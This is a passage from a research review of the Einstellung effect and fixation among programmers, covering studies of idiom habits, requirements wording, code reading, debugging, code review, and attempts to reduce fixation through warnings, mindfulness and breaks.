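The other tasks were to check whether a value is text, to add up numbers, and to change each letter of a word. The researchers gave all four tasks to 129 Python developers and asked them to tick the functions they knew from a list. They counted a developer as having a mental set if the developer solved a task in the discouraged way but had ticked the recommended function.

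By that standard, 57 of the 129 developers (44%) had at least one mental set. Most of these had only one, and nobody had all four. Mental sets appeared in 76 of the 516 answers (about 15%). The share of developers is higher because each had four chances to show one.

Ticking a function on a list is weak evidence that a developer could have used it, because they may recognize the name `enumerate` without knowing when it is useful. In the chess experiments, players showed that they could find the better move once the familiar one no longer worked. An equivalent test for programmers would be to forbid `range` and see whether the same people used `enumerate`.

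It is also debatable how much better the recommended versions are. Sergeyuk and colleagues describe them as faster, but the screening task used a seven-letter word, so no one would notice the difference. Even the general claim about speed is doubtful for one of the recommended forms, the list comprehension (a compact way to build a list). Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Faster or Slower?*, timed nine Python idioms, including this one, in about 79,000 pairs of code fragments. The idioms usually sped up artificial examples but were more likely to slow down code from real projects, and the differences were generally small. The researchers did not time the other three recommended forms. Those may still be easier to read, but readability is partly a matter of taste. One developer in the experiment considered replacing a loop with a list comprehension and said the comprehension would be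 harder to understand when looking for errors.

A week or more after the screening, Sergeyuk and colleagues invited the 57 developers to an experiment, and 39 finished it. The developers solved four tasks like the earlier ones, then four more with the same structure but different wording. This time the instructions asked for the most efficient code. Between the two sets, one group's editor switched from a light to a dark colour scheme or the reverse. A second group got the same switch and a message saying the first tasks had been a warm-up and they should forget them. A control group continued without either.

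In theory, an unfamiliar screen might make the tasks feel new, so that people would think about them afresh instead of answering automatically. The instruction to forget was meant to weaken the influence of a method's past success, which is one of the factors that determine people's choices in ACT-R.

Neither treatment helped. Only two of the 39 developers switched to a recommended version, and both were in the control group. This doesn't show that the treatments did harm, because two developers picked at random from the 39 would both come from the ten-person control group about 6% of the time. The treatments also made no detectable difference to how long developers took, and developers rated the colour change 0.97 out of 5 for helpfulness.

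One possible reason is that the treatments were mild. Developers often change colour schemes, and Sergeyuk and colleagues chose this change partly because it would not disrupt normal work. But perhaps there was little Einstellung effect to overcome. A developer who sees no advantage in `enumerate` has no reason to switch to it, even when the colour scheme changes. One developer said the tasks were so simple that it was hard to use a different solution.

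The two developers who switched are the best evidence of the Einstellung effect in this experiment. They said they had remembered a more efficient function, so they evidently knew it and thought it better, but had not thought of it the first time. We can't tell whether the other 37 were blocked from thinking of an alternative or preferred the solution they used.

### Why the studies disagree about experience

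The developers with a mental set had used Python for 25 months on average, compared with 37 months for the rest. So the less experienced programmers kept to old habits more, whereas among the Philippine students the stronger ones repeated themselves more.

The contradiction is mostly explained by the studies counting different things. Obispo and colleagues counted any repeated approach, good or bad, as long as the program wasn't full of errors. Skilled students score higher on this measure because they write more programs that qualify and have less reason to abandon an approach that works. Sergeyuk and colleagues counted only the use of a discouraged form, which becomes less common with experience as programmers gradually learn the recommended forms, often from colleagues or from tools that flag the old ones. An experienced developer who writes `enumerate` without thinking is also following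 a habit, but this second measure doesn't include it because the form is recommended.

Neither result therefore provides much evidence on whether skill makes programmers less likely to fixate on a familiar idea. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare people who all know the better solution equally well, and show only some of them the familiar one. The chess experiments have the same problem, but they at least included positions without the familiar move.

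Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that less experienced programmers are more likely to write code with errors, but their experiment can't support that. They deliberately tested matters of style rather than bugs, so a developer who used the discouraged form missed a possible improvement, not an error. In the main experiment, they also told developers that nobody would check whether the code was correct.

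### How requirements narrow a design

Before any code is written, designers decide what the program should do, often working from a list of requirements that may include doubtful ideas along with essential ones. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, tested whether the wording of such a list affects the resulting designs.

Researchers gave postgraduate students with at least a year of experience in software development a list of 25 features for a health and fitness app, and an hour to sketch a design on paper. Some students received the features as ideas ("The system might measure calorie intake"), and others received them as requirements ("The system shall measure calorie intake"). In a second experiment, the requirements also came in order of priority. The researchers assigned the versions at random, and judges who did not know which version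 a student had seen scored each design from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

| Experiment | Wording | Students | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | "might" | 21 | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| UK | "shall" | 21 | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland | "might" | 17 | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland | "shall", with priorities | 17 | 2.06 | 3.12 |

Changing a single word made the designs less original and more practical, and adding priorities had a similar effect. All four differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 to 0.02). Which designs are better depends on what the client wants, and someone who needs a dependable app might prefer the ones based on requirements.

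Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word "shall" makes designers fixate on the listed features. As a rough check, they asked the students how important the list had been to them. Students who had received requirements rated it higher, but those ratings explained little of the loss of originality. A simpler explanation is that "shall" is an instruction, and a designer who follows a client's instructions may have plenty of other ideas and reasonably leave them out. The experiment also doesn't involve a familiar solution, so it shows that a given text can narrow people's work, but it doesn't demonstrate the Einstellung effect.

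*How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues, 2021) examined how designers reason about such a list. The researchers recorded nine pairs of professional developers and twelve pairs of students as they talked through the same task. They counted 1,006 instances of fixation, such as accepting a requirement without discussion, and 298 of critical thinking. In both groups, about three quarters of the instances were fixation. Pairs with more experience tended to show more fixation (a correlation of 0.53).

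These totals are hard to interpret because every pair worked from "shall" requirements. Pairs given a list of ideas instead might have accepted just as many without comment. More than half of the instances of fixation (517) involved accepting an early idea, and people with an hour to design an app have to accept most of their ideas quickly. The correlation with experience also uses raw counts, so experienced pairs may just have made more decisions aloud.

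In the same recordings, only two of the 21 pairs questioned any of the requirements that the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent or badly thought out. Both were among the nine professional pairs. The other designers were overlooking flaws as well as better alternatives, although we don't know how many of them noticed a problem and kept quiet because they thought the requirements weren't theirs to change.

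### Professional developers at work

Laboratory tasks are short and artificial, so Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (*A Tale from the Trenches*, 2020) watched ten developers at a software company do their normal work for up to an hour each. They divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or editing a line, checked each for signs of bias, and recorded which ones the developers later undid, redid or threw away.

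Fixation was the most common category, with 477 actions, and developers later reversed 428 of them (90%). They reversed only 31% of the actions that showed no bias. In one case, a developer kept rewriting a query function that returned nothing. After five attempts, he noticed that the programming environment had stopped working, so he had to restart it and try all five again.

The category is much broader than the Einstellung effect, because it covers any case in which a developer keeps an initial assumption despite evidence against it, whether or not the assumption came from a familiar solution. The labelling may also have inflated the link with reversals, because an hour spent on an idea that turned out to be wrong looks like fixation, when the same persistence might have passed for determination if the idea had worked.

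Counting reversals also misses the kind of case that Luchins studied, in which someone uses a familiar plan that works and overlooks a better one. A developer who does this has nothing to undo. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell how many actions an ideal solution would have taken. Their figures therefore reflect the effort spent on ideas that failed, and can't be used to estimate how often a working solution kept developers from seeing a better one.

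More recent research with professionals has studied AI tools. In *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Prikladnicki and colleagues (2026) gave 18 pairs of software professionals 90 minutes and an optional chatbot to design an app for finding bicycle parking. Thirteen pairs produced a design with at least one creative element, such as tracking how full each bike park was. The researchers credit most of the creativity to the people, and say that the chatbot sometimes hindered them by suggesting complex solutions or prolonging digressions. But all the pairs had access to the chatbot and only two chose not to use it, so we can't tell which ideas the others would have had without it. The sessions, held in 2023 and early 2024, also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model than current ones.

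In an older experiment, Allen and Parsons asked developers to write database queries, either from scratch or by changing ones that someone else had written. According to *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022), the developers who changed existing queries were faster, but their answers were less accurate and they were more overconfident about them. So a ready-made solution can lead people to miss errors as well as improvements. But familiarity may not be the cause, since people may check any query less carefully when they didn't write it.

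## Experts reading and debugging code

Someone who reads code starts with a finished solution and has to work out what it does. Recognizing a programming plan makes this faster, because the reader can assume most of the details instead of checking them. The risk is that one of these assumptions is wrong. Most experiments on reading code therefore test whether people notice errors and oddities, whereas the chess experiments tested whether players could find a better solution.

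### Programs that break convention

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers know both programming plans and conventions for combining them. For example, a variable's name should reflect its purpose, and a line shouldn't do two jobs when only one is obvious. To test the idea, they wrote pairs of short programs, one that followed the conventions and one that broke them, and gave the programs to experts and novices.

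Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, reprints a pair that calculates the average of some numbers, with 99999 marking the end of the input. The originals are in Pascal, but the same logic works in Python. The first version follows convention:

```python
total = 0
count = 0
num = None
while num != 99999:
    num = int(input())
    if num != 99999:
        total = total + num
        count = count + 1
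print(total / count)
```

The second doesn't:

```python
total = -99999
count = -1
num = None
while num != 99999:
    num = int(input())
    total = total + num
    count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

The second version adds the end marker, 99999, to the total and counts it as one of the numbers. To offset this, it starts the total at −99999 and the count at −1. If the input is 4, 8 and 99999, both versions reach a total of 12 and a count of 2, and print 6.

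Soloway and Ehrlich erased the line that sets the starting count and asked people to fill in whatever best completed the program, without telling them what the program was for. In the first version, the answer is 0. In the second, a starting count of 0 would give a final count of 3, and the program would print 4. It would still run normally, so only someone who checked the result would find the mistake.

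Experts did better than novices overall, and people did better on the conventional programs. But experts' scores fell more than novices' when programs broke convention, and experts tended to fill in the conventional line even where it was wrong. Those mistakes are more informative than the larger drop in scores, which could arise partly because novices who struggle with conventional programs have less room to fall. If the unconventional programs had merely been confusing, the experts' wrong answers should have varied more.

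The experts relied on their expectations, but this doesn't show that they were fixated on them. Someone who doesn't know a program's purpose has good reason to guess that a count starts at 0, since it nearly always does. To show fixation, the experimenters would have had to tell people what the program should do, make clear that the usual answer might be wrong, and see whether they still couldn't find −1. The novices can't serve as a control group for this, just as beginners can't in chess, because they lack much more than the familiar plan.

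The importance of plans may also depend on the programming language. David Gilmore and Thomas Green reported in 1988 that highlighting the plans in a program helped Pascal programmers find errors but did not help Basic programmers.

In a later experiment, reported in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people who knew some Python to predict exactly what ten short programs would print. One program calculated the product and sum of some numbers, and some versions of it had similarly odd starting values. In these versions the sum started at 1 instead of 0, and in one of them the product also started at 0 instead of 1. Hansen and colleagues predicted that experienced programmers would make more errors on the odd versions because they would assume the usual starting values.

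The results did not support the prediction. People scored lowest on the conventional version, probably because they had to multiply 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 in their heads, whereas a product that starts at 0 stays at 0. These readers could see the starting values on the screen, while those in Soloway and Ehrlich's earlier experiment had to supply the value themselves. Expectations may affect readers more when they have to fill a gap in the code than when they can see the number.

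Readers do seem to register unusual code quickly. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) combined eye tracking with recordings of brain activity. ("Fixation" here means a pause of the eye.) People took longer over confusing snippets and understood fewer of them correctly. The recordings also showed a stronger response at the front of the head than for clear code, between 0.39 and 0.66 seconds after people first looked at the confusing part. A similar response occurs when people read a word that is unexpected but plausible.

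This is evidence that readers have expectations and revise them, not that they get stuck. It also suggests why an error that looks like ordinary code may be harder to catch than an odd-looking one. It may not surprise readers, so they may not slow down.

### What experience makes people overlook

Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, found that experts' mental representations of a program centre on what it does, while novices' centre on the details of how it works. In *When Novices Surpass Experts* (1984), Adelson reported that this difference can put experts at a disadvantage. Novices did better than experts on questions about how a program worked, although experts did better on questions about what it did.

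The experts did worse on one type of question, probably because they had paid attention to something else. This explanation doesn't require a familiar solution to have blocked their thinking. The result also doesn't show that experience makes people worse programmers, although the title is easy to misread that way. A programmer who remembers that a program sorts a list, but not how, can usually look at the code again.

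Skilled programmers probably do not always neglect how a program works, either. Détienne describes a 1987 study in which Nancy Pennington asked programmers to read a short program and then answer questions about it. They answered questions about the order of its steps faster and more accurately than questions about its purpose. After they had worked on changing the program, they understood its purpose better, but apparently understood the order of its steps less well. Pennington did not repeat Adelson's experiment, but what programmers learn about a program seems to depend on the task.

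Détienne's own experiments are more relevant to missed errors. Experienced programmers read a Pascal program one line at a time and said what they expected to come next. For example, they expected a loop when they saw a whole-number variable called I, and when it started at 1, they expected a later line to add 1 to it. These expectations could also change what people remembered. One person recalled a "repeat" loop as the more typical "while" loop, and another recalled that the code had a separate subprogram for creating files, which it did not.

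In another of Détienne's experiments, experts looked for errors in a program that someone else had written. They had difficulty finding some errors where they strongly expected a particular value, because they did not check whether the value was there. A familiar plan seems to have kept them from noticing these errors. To establish that the plan was responsible, an experimenter would have to put the same errors where readers have no strong expectation and see whether they find them more often.

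Détienne thinks people are even more likely to make this mistake with their own code, because they have stronger expectations about it. That is plausible, but an experiment with other people's code can't test it.

Hansen and colleagues found an error of this type that became more common with experience. One program filtered two lists of numbers, keeping those within a certain range, and printed the results. It then printed the numbers that the two *original* lists had in common, which were 8, 9 and 0. But 22% of people answered only 8, and one of them explained that they had compared the filtered lists because that seemed the logical next step.

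In their statistical model, the odds of this error are 0.13 for someone with no Python experience and are multiplied by 1.44 for each year of experience, which gives a probability of about 12% for a beginner and 45% after five years. The second figure is uncertain because more than half of the participants had a year's experience or less. The researchers also give the significance level as p < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05, and they ran so many comparisons across the ten programs that a few could have looked significant by chance.

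If the result is real, experience made it harder for readers to notice a flaw in their own interpretation. The result doesn't show that they were stuck, because they gave one final answer and nobody told them it was wrong. They might have corrected it at once if they had been able to run the program.

Experience usually helped in this experiment, and it sometimes made people less dependent on convention. One program defined its functions in a different order from the one in which it used them. Using a model, Hansen and colleagues estimate that this delayed someone with no Python experience by 21 seconds, but that each year of experience reduced the delay by about 7 seconds, so it would disappear after three years. They suggest that real programs often define functions out of order, so programmers learn not to expect them in order.

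Détienne reports a similar result from a 1988 experiment with Soloway. Experts worked through programs that calculate averages, using example values to check how the parts interacted, even when the programs were conventional. They seem to have learned that the counter in such programs often causes trouble. Experience can therefore teach programmers which familiar code to distrust, but only if they have met the problem before.

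All of these tasks involved very short programs, and most did not let participants test them. In *Towards a Cognitive Model of Dynamic Debugging*, Hu, Santiesteban and colleagues had 28 people debug Python programs with different kinds of variable names. The names affected how hard people's brains appeared to work but made no detectable difference to how quickly or successfully they fixed the errors. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest difference, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the earlier results to ordinary work, since an effect on one step of reading may not change the final result.

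### Debugging from a wrong idea

Debugging is a better setting than code reading for studying fixation. The programmer knows that something is wrong and has to find the cause, usually by forming a hypothesis and testing it. Someone who keeps a hypothesis after the evidence contradicts it is stuck in a way that a reader who makes a single wrong guess is not.

In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) recorded sixteen professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane thinking aloud as they debugged a COBOL program that printed a sales report. The program was supposed to print the customer number only when the customer changed. To do this, it set a marker to "YES" at each change and back to "NO" after printing the number. Vessey removed the line that set the marker back to "NO", so after the first change the number appeared on every line.

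Half of the programmers had this version. The other half had an easier one, in which the same mistake affected the branch number and made the salesperson and customer numbers repeat as well. Everyone had the program, some of the input, the faulty report and a correct one, so they could see that the output was wrong, but the cause was hard to find.

Nine of the sixteen people stated a total of nineteen hypotheses, and only one person named the marker as the cause. The most common idea, mentioned nine times, was that the program did not clear the old line before printing the next. The faulty report contradicted this, because its first part was correct, which would not have happened if old text always stayed on the line. Even so, four of the eight wrong repairs submitted were attempts to clear all or part of the line.

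Vessey distinguishes two ways of searching for a bug. In a depth-first search, the programmer pursues one suspected cause and drops it only when forced to. In a breadth-first search, the programmer keeps several possibilities open while getting to know the program. Four programmers searched depth-first. They settled on a hypothesis early and were so sure of it that they either did not work out how the program was organized or did not check their repair properly. Three of them ignored signs that the hypothesis might be wrong.

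The table compares these four with everyone else, using averages calculated from the individual times that Vessey gives.

| Version of the error | Depth-first: people | Depth-first: average time | Others: people | Others: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1 | 20 min 50 s | 7 | 16 min 49 s |
| Harder | 3 | 35 min 26 s | 5 | 20 min 59 s |

Sticking with a wrong idea seems to have slowed programmers down, at least with the harder error. But only three people did this, and the slowest programmer was not one of them. He found the error after about 13 and a half minutes, then spent another 25 minutes making sure, because he still didn't understand how the program worked.

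These recordings are good evidence of fixation, since the programmers kept to one idea while evidence against it was available to them. They are weaker evidence that the idea's familiarity caused the fixation. Forgetting to clear a line may be a common mistake that comes to mind easily, but Vessey did not measure how often the programmers had encountered it. Nobody worked on a version of the problem that obviously ruled out this explanation, so we can't tell whether the same people would have found the real cause sooner in that case.

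Vessey concludes that experts were less committed to their first guesses than novices, though those guesses were no better. All four depth-first searchers were novices by Vessey's classification, but that classification came from the same recordings. Vessey counted how often people switched between activities, went back to look at the problem again, or moved to another part of the program, and called the eight with the smoother searches experts. Someone stuck on a wrong idea is likely to go back and forth more, and so to be classed as a novice.

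The programmers' managers had also rated them, mostly by length of experience, and these ratings matched Vessey's labels for only ten of the sixteen. The fastest programmer had been practising for two weeks. Vessey's labels predicted debugging time much better than the managers' ratings did. Vessey's experts averaged 15 minutes 40 seconds and novices 28 minutes 3 seconds, whereas the managers' two groups differed by only about three minutes. We would expect this if programmers who search smoothly also search quickly, whatever their general skill.

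The managers' ratings provide some independent support. Five people submitted wrong repairs, and their managers had classed four of them as novices. *Learning and Teaching Programming*, a review of earlier research, also describes experts as flexible and willing to give up doubtful hypotheses. But to find out whether skill prevents fixation, a researcher would have to measure skill on different programs, then give everyone the same misleading clue.

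Thinking aloud can reveal which ideas people consider and how long they keep them, which a score or a time can't, but it misses ideas that people don't voice. Seven of Vessey's programmers never stated a hypothesis, though some of them must have had one.

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020), twenty graduate students, many of whom also worked as developers, tried to fix three small web programs. They first saw only how each program misbehaved, then received the code, and finally could edit and run it. At each stage they wrote down their hypotheses about what was wrong.

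In the twenty sessions without any other help, people had few ideas, and most of those ideas were wrong. The table shows the running totals across these sessions.

| Stage | Hypotheses so far | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the program misbehave | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Reading the code | 35 | 9 (26%) |
| Editing and running the code | 38 | 15 (39%) |

Alaboudi and LaToza estimated that people who had the correct hypothesis by the second stage were five times as likely to fix the program. A wrong first hypothesis may hold people back, but a simpler explanation is that those who knew more about web programming could have been better at both guessing the cause and fixing it. The researchers adjusted for experience and for scores on a nine-question test, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

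A low number of hypotheses is not a sign of fixation either, because someone with only one idea may be stuck on it or may not know enough to think of another. The researchers' recordings of three developers who broadcast their work online include a clear example of the second case, a developer who was willing to change his mind but lacked the right idea. He spent about twenty minutes trying several explanations for an error message, including typing mistakes and the wrong compiler. Two viewers then suggested that he had not connected an outside library to his program correctly, and he fixed it after a short search.

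In some sessions, Alaboudi and LaToza gave people two possible explanations for the bug along with the code, always with the wrong one first. People fixed 16 of 20 programs (80%) with these suggestions and 11 of 20 (55%) without any help. If people tended to fixate on the first suggestion they saw, putting the wrong one first should have done some harm. The researchers describe people with suggestions as six times more likely to succeed, but that figure compares the odds of success after statistical adjustments, not the success rates.

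This is encouraging, but people saw the correct explanation alongside the wrong one, with instructions for testing both. Showing a group only the wrong explanation would have better tested whether it could mislead people. In a third set of sessions, people were instead given two possible locations for the error, and they fixed 13 of 20. That is not reliably better than no help, so knowing where to look seems less useful than having an idea of what is wrong.

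Chattopadhyay and colleagues watched a developer rewrite a working query five times when the fault was in the programming environment. The developer was fixated in much the same way as Vessey's four programmers. Such observations show that fixation happens in real projects and wastes time. They can't show what caused it, because each developer faces a different task and nobody does the same task without the misleading idea.

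### Testing and reviewing other people's code

Testers can miss errors because of the inputs they choose. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994), Barbee Teasley and colleagues reported that testers mostly tried inputs the program was supposed to accept and neglected those it was supposed to reject. For example, if a form accepts ages from 18 to 65, such a tester might enter 30 and 45 but never −5 or a word. The tests pass, and the tester concludes that the form works.

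The testers' behavior is closer to confirmation bias than to the Einstellung effect. They may have missed flaws because they were stuck on one idea of how people would use the program, or because they decided that ordinary inputs matter most, which is often true. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't include a familiar solution that the researchers could remove.

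Code review offers a more direct way to test how a first idea affects people. Reviewers can usually see earlier comments on a change before they have formed their own opinion. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Davide Spadini, Gül Çalikli and Alberto Bacchelli tested whether these comments steer later reviewers. They had 85 developers review code and showed some of them an existing comment that pointed out a bug.

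When the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers don't normally look for, developers who saw it were more likely to find another bug of the same type. It had no clear effect when it concerned a type they would have looked for anyway. The researchers did not find that the comment made developers more likely to miss other types of bugs, although a separate psychological test suggested that about 70% of them were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily.

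That result differs from what Bilalić and McLeod describe in radiologists, who often overlook further signs of illness once they have found the first. The difference may be because a colleague had already reported the bug, so the reviewer still had to find something else to contribute. A radiologist who has found an abnormality may feel the job is done.

The result doesn't rule out a small negative effect, since an experiment with 85 people can miss one. It also applies only to comments that identify a genuine error. Such a comment gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious of the code, whereas a familiar solution that looks correct gives them a reason to stop searching. Spadini and colleagues counted the bugs people found and did not ask for better designs, so they didn't test whether reviewers who see a working solution have more trouble thinking of another.

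## Attempts to reduce the effect

The most obvious remedy for the Einstellung effect is to warn people about it. Luchins told some of his groups "Don't be blind", and Neroni and Crilly (2020) put the resulting reduction at about 55% in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*. If 80% of people would otherwise have given the long answer, a reduction of that size would mean about 36% still gave it after the warning.

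In a series of puzzles, such a warning is also a hint, because someone who hears "Don't be blind" after solving five similar problems can guess that there is a shortcut to find. At work, people don't know in advance which tasks have a shortcut, so they would have to stay alert through many that don't.

Luchins's other attempts worked less well. In the opening of their 1950 paper, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, the Luchinses describe their earlier efforts to prevent or weaken the set as mostly ineffective. They next tried using real jars and liquid, which hardly helped either.

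### Warnings and demonstrations

Later researchers have had mixed results with warnings. In 1993, Smith, Ward and Schumacher told people that examples like those they had just seen restrict creativity, and asked them to try not to restrict their ideas. According to Neroni and Crilly's review, the warned participants' ideas resembled the examples as much as unwarned participants' ideas did.

*Overcoming Internal and External Fixation in Problem Solving* (Salvi, Wiley and Smith, 2024) found that warning people about misleading solutions sometimes lowered their scores when they had to complete words with missing letters. Among the people who were warned, success depended on working memory capacity, possibly because they had to keep the wrong word in mind to avoid it.

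Neroni and Crilly suspect that warnings fail because people expect others to get stuck but not themselves. To test this, they gave one group a series of water-jar problems and then pointed out that the last had a simpler solution, which nearly everyone had missed. A second group read about the same puzzle and about fixation, and had to pass a quiz before going on. A control group only did arithmetic with the long formula.

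Everyone then looked for the shortest path of words through grids of letters. Six practice grids had the same ten-letter path. A two-solution grid had both that path and a six-letter path, and a one-solution grid had only the six-letter path.

| Group | People | Took the long path on the two-solution grid | Solved the one-solution grid | Average time of those who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
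| Saw their own mistake | 36 | 72% | 33% | 11 seconds |
| Read a general warning | 35 | 94% | 26% | 30 seconds |
| Control | 38 | 92% | 18% | 29 seconds |

The general warning had no detectable effect. Seeing their own mistake helped some people on the two-solution grid (p = 0.01), though 26 of the 36 still took the long path. The difference between the groups' success rates on the one-solution grid could easily be due to chance.

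It isn't clear what the people who improved had learned. They may have learned what kind of trick to expect from these experimenters, because they had just solved a run of similar problems that ended with a hidden shortcut, and the grids followed the same pattern. Unlike the others, they had also practised looking for the fewest steps. To test whether hearing about the missed solution caused the improvement, Neroni and Crilly would have needed another group that solved the jar problems without being told about it. The session took about 40 minutes, so the study couldn't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

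### Mindfulness training

Mindfulness means paying attention to present experience without judging it, which in theory should help people look at each problem afresh. In *Mind the Trap*, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) first compared 12 experienced meditators with 15 people who had signed up for their first retreat. On a water-jar task, participants got a point for each later problem on which they used the long formula, or took more than a minute when only the short one worked. The meditators averaged 1.17 out of 5 and the others 2.93. People who keep meditating for years may differ from beginners in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that meditation made them more flexible.

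The second experiment is better evidence because Greenberg and colleagues randomly assigned 76 students to a six-week course or a waiting list. The course consisted of seven two-hour sessions, half a day of silent practice and at least twenty minutes of daily meditation at home. After dropouts and exclusions, the 27 students who took the course scored 2.19 out of 6, compared with 3.42 for the 26 on the waiting list.

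The difference is a little over half a standard deviation. Greenberg and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the result is less secure than it first appears.

The researchers also wanted to check that the groups had been equally rigid before the course. Since the water-jar task works only once per person, they used a letter maze instead. The future meditators scored somewhat lower on it (2.78 against 3.50), though the difference could be due to chance. But people's scores on the maze and the jars were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10), so maze scores are a poor guide to how the groups would have done on the jars, and only the random assignment supports the comparison. The low correlation is another reason to doubt that either task measures a general tendency to get stuck.

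The students on the waiting list had no course, so any benefit could have come from the hours of group activity or from participants wanting the course to work. In *Cognitive Effects of Mindfulness Training*, Wimmer, Bellingrath and von Stockhausen (2016) included a concentration course for comparison in a pilot study of 34 schoolchildren. They predicted that mindfulness would improve flexibility, but the gains they reported were in suppressing unwanted responses and in using the information at hand instead of a schema. With so few children, they could easily have missed a gain in flexibility.

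### Changing the form of the task

An experimenter can present the same problem differently instead of trying to make people more alert. In *Einstellung defused*, Vallee-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn (2011) gave some people water-jar problems on paper and others real jars at a sink. In two experiments, people with real jars kept to the long method significantly less than people working on paper.

This conflicts with the Luchinses' result from 1950. The long method required extra pouring in both cases, so that inconvenience can't be the whole explanation. In the newer experiments, visuospatial skill was related to how far people kept to the long method, but only when they handled the jars. Perhaps people handling the jars judged amounts of water by eye instead of reusing a formula. If so, handling the jars helped by changing how people solved the problem, and a physical version of a task might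 do little if it doesn't change their method.

How other solutions are presented can also matter. In *Formulating or Fixating*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 182 people search a grid of 10,000 locations for the highest score. Everyone received example locations with their scores. People did worse when the examples came in a list than when they appeared on the grid or in a drop-down menu. With a list, people more often started from a promising spot and made small improvements, which is a poor strategy on a grid with many false peaks.

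People had no familiar method for this task, so the fixation came from examples they had just seen. Examples on the grid may also have helped by showing how the scores were distributed, which is useful whether or not people are fixated. For programmers in their own field, researchers tried only one change of form, a new colour scheme, and it had no detectable benefit.

### Breaks and forgetting

If a wrong idea blocks a better one because it is fresh in memory, a break should help. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people who had failed to solve word problems took breaks of different lengths. Those who had seen misleading clues were more likely to succeed if they had forgotten the clues, and they forgot more after longer breaks. A rival explanation is that switching attention to something else is enough, and the length of the break doesn't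 matter.

A break may work less well when the wrong idea comes from years of experience. In a further experiment, Wiley had forty people attempt the baseball word problems twice, with the second attempt either immediately after the first or after ten minutes of other demanding tasks. Half had first memorized phrases that suggested wrong answers. The table shows the average share of initially failed problems that they solved on the second attempt.

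| Problems | Less baseball knowledge, no break | Less baseball knowledge, break | More baseball knowledge, no break | More baseball knowledge, break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 32% | 40% | 56% | 21% |
| Misleading | 7% | 21% | 12% | 11% |
| Neutral, wrong answers memorized | 20% | 35% | 50% | 29% |
| Misleading, wrong answers memorized | 11% | 27% | 30% | 9% |

The break helped people who knew less about baseball and seemed to harm those who knew more. Wiley suggests that knowledgeable people think of the same baseball answer each time they return to a problem, so they do better if they keep working until they get past it. But their largest drop was on neutral problems, which had nothing to do with baseball, and each figure comes from only about five people. The result is weak evidence that breaks hurt experts, though it does give a reason not to assume that breaks help them.

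*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes some of the best-known evidence that breaks help, an experiment by Silveira in which people had to join pieces of chain into a necklace within a budget. One group resumed work after a short questionnaire and another after four hours. People who take a break from this problem tend to solve it more often, but they haven't practised a method that could block the solution. They may do better because they return with more energy or keep thinking about the problem during the break.

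A more direct approach is to tell people to forget particular misleading items. Gauselmann and Tempel (2024) report in *Preventing fixation* that this protected people from getting stuck on later word problems. A similar instruction had no detectable effect on Python developers, possibly because a method they use every week is harder to discard than a word learned minutes ago.

### Showing that the familiar idea fails

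Every chess expert who had missed the three-move mate found it once the experimenters moved one piece to rule out the familiar win. The evidence for removing the familiar solution is stronger than the evidence for any warning, course or break, and it comes from experts working in their own field. In Sheridan and Reingold's study, experts also abandoned familiar moves that they could see were blunders.

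People don't always find another method when a familiar one fails, though. Many water-jar solvers remained stuck on the one-solution problem. The chess players already knew the better pattern well, whereas a novice who gives up the only method they have practised must work out a new one.

This remedy is also hard to use when the familiar solution works. A reviewer can't make correct code fail, but could ask how to solve the problem if the familiar approach were not allowed. This imitates moving the chess piece, except that the reviewer has to imagine the restriction. None of the experiments described here tested whether imagining it is enough.

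In some design experiments, the first idea contains a fault. Wiley describes a 1991 experiment in which David Jansson and Steven Smith asked advanced design students to design a spill-proof coffee mug without a mouthpiece. Students who had seen an example with a mouthpiece were much more likely to include one. Neroni and Crilly report that when Jansson and Smith told people to avoid the specific faulty features, this did not reduce how much they copied the example.

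In 2005, Chrysikou and Weisberg got a better result with a similar instruction in *Following the wrong footsteps*. People tended to copy pictures of flawed designs, even though they consulted the instructions for the problem, but they copied less when asked to avoid the bad features. Neroni and Crilly say that this request eliminated the copying. Chrysikou and Weisberg analysed 176 recordings of people thinking aloud, then found the same pattern in 60 people who worked silently, so talking is unlikely to have caused it.

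Both experiments show that people can reproduce a fault from an example they have just seen. But the instruction that helped specified what to avoid, so people didn't have to find the fault themselves. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how to catch silent flaws, which nobody can list for the reviewer in advance. Designing a mug is also different from checking one, and the students might have noticed the mouthpiece at once if someone had asked them to compare the example with the instructions.

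### Procedures that a reviewer could use

A second person may supply ideas that an expert wouldn't think of alone. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, note that in earlier experiments warnings and breaks had not helped knowledgeable people, but hints about the answer during a break had. They therefore had pairs of students solve ten misleading baseball problems together. Pairs with one knowledgeable student and one novice solved about eight, while pairs of two novices or two knowledgeable students solved about six.

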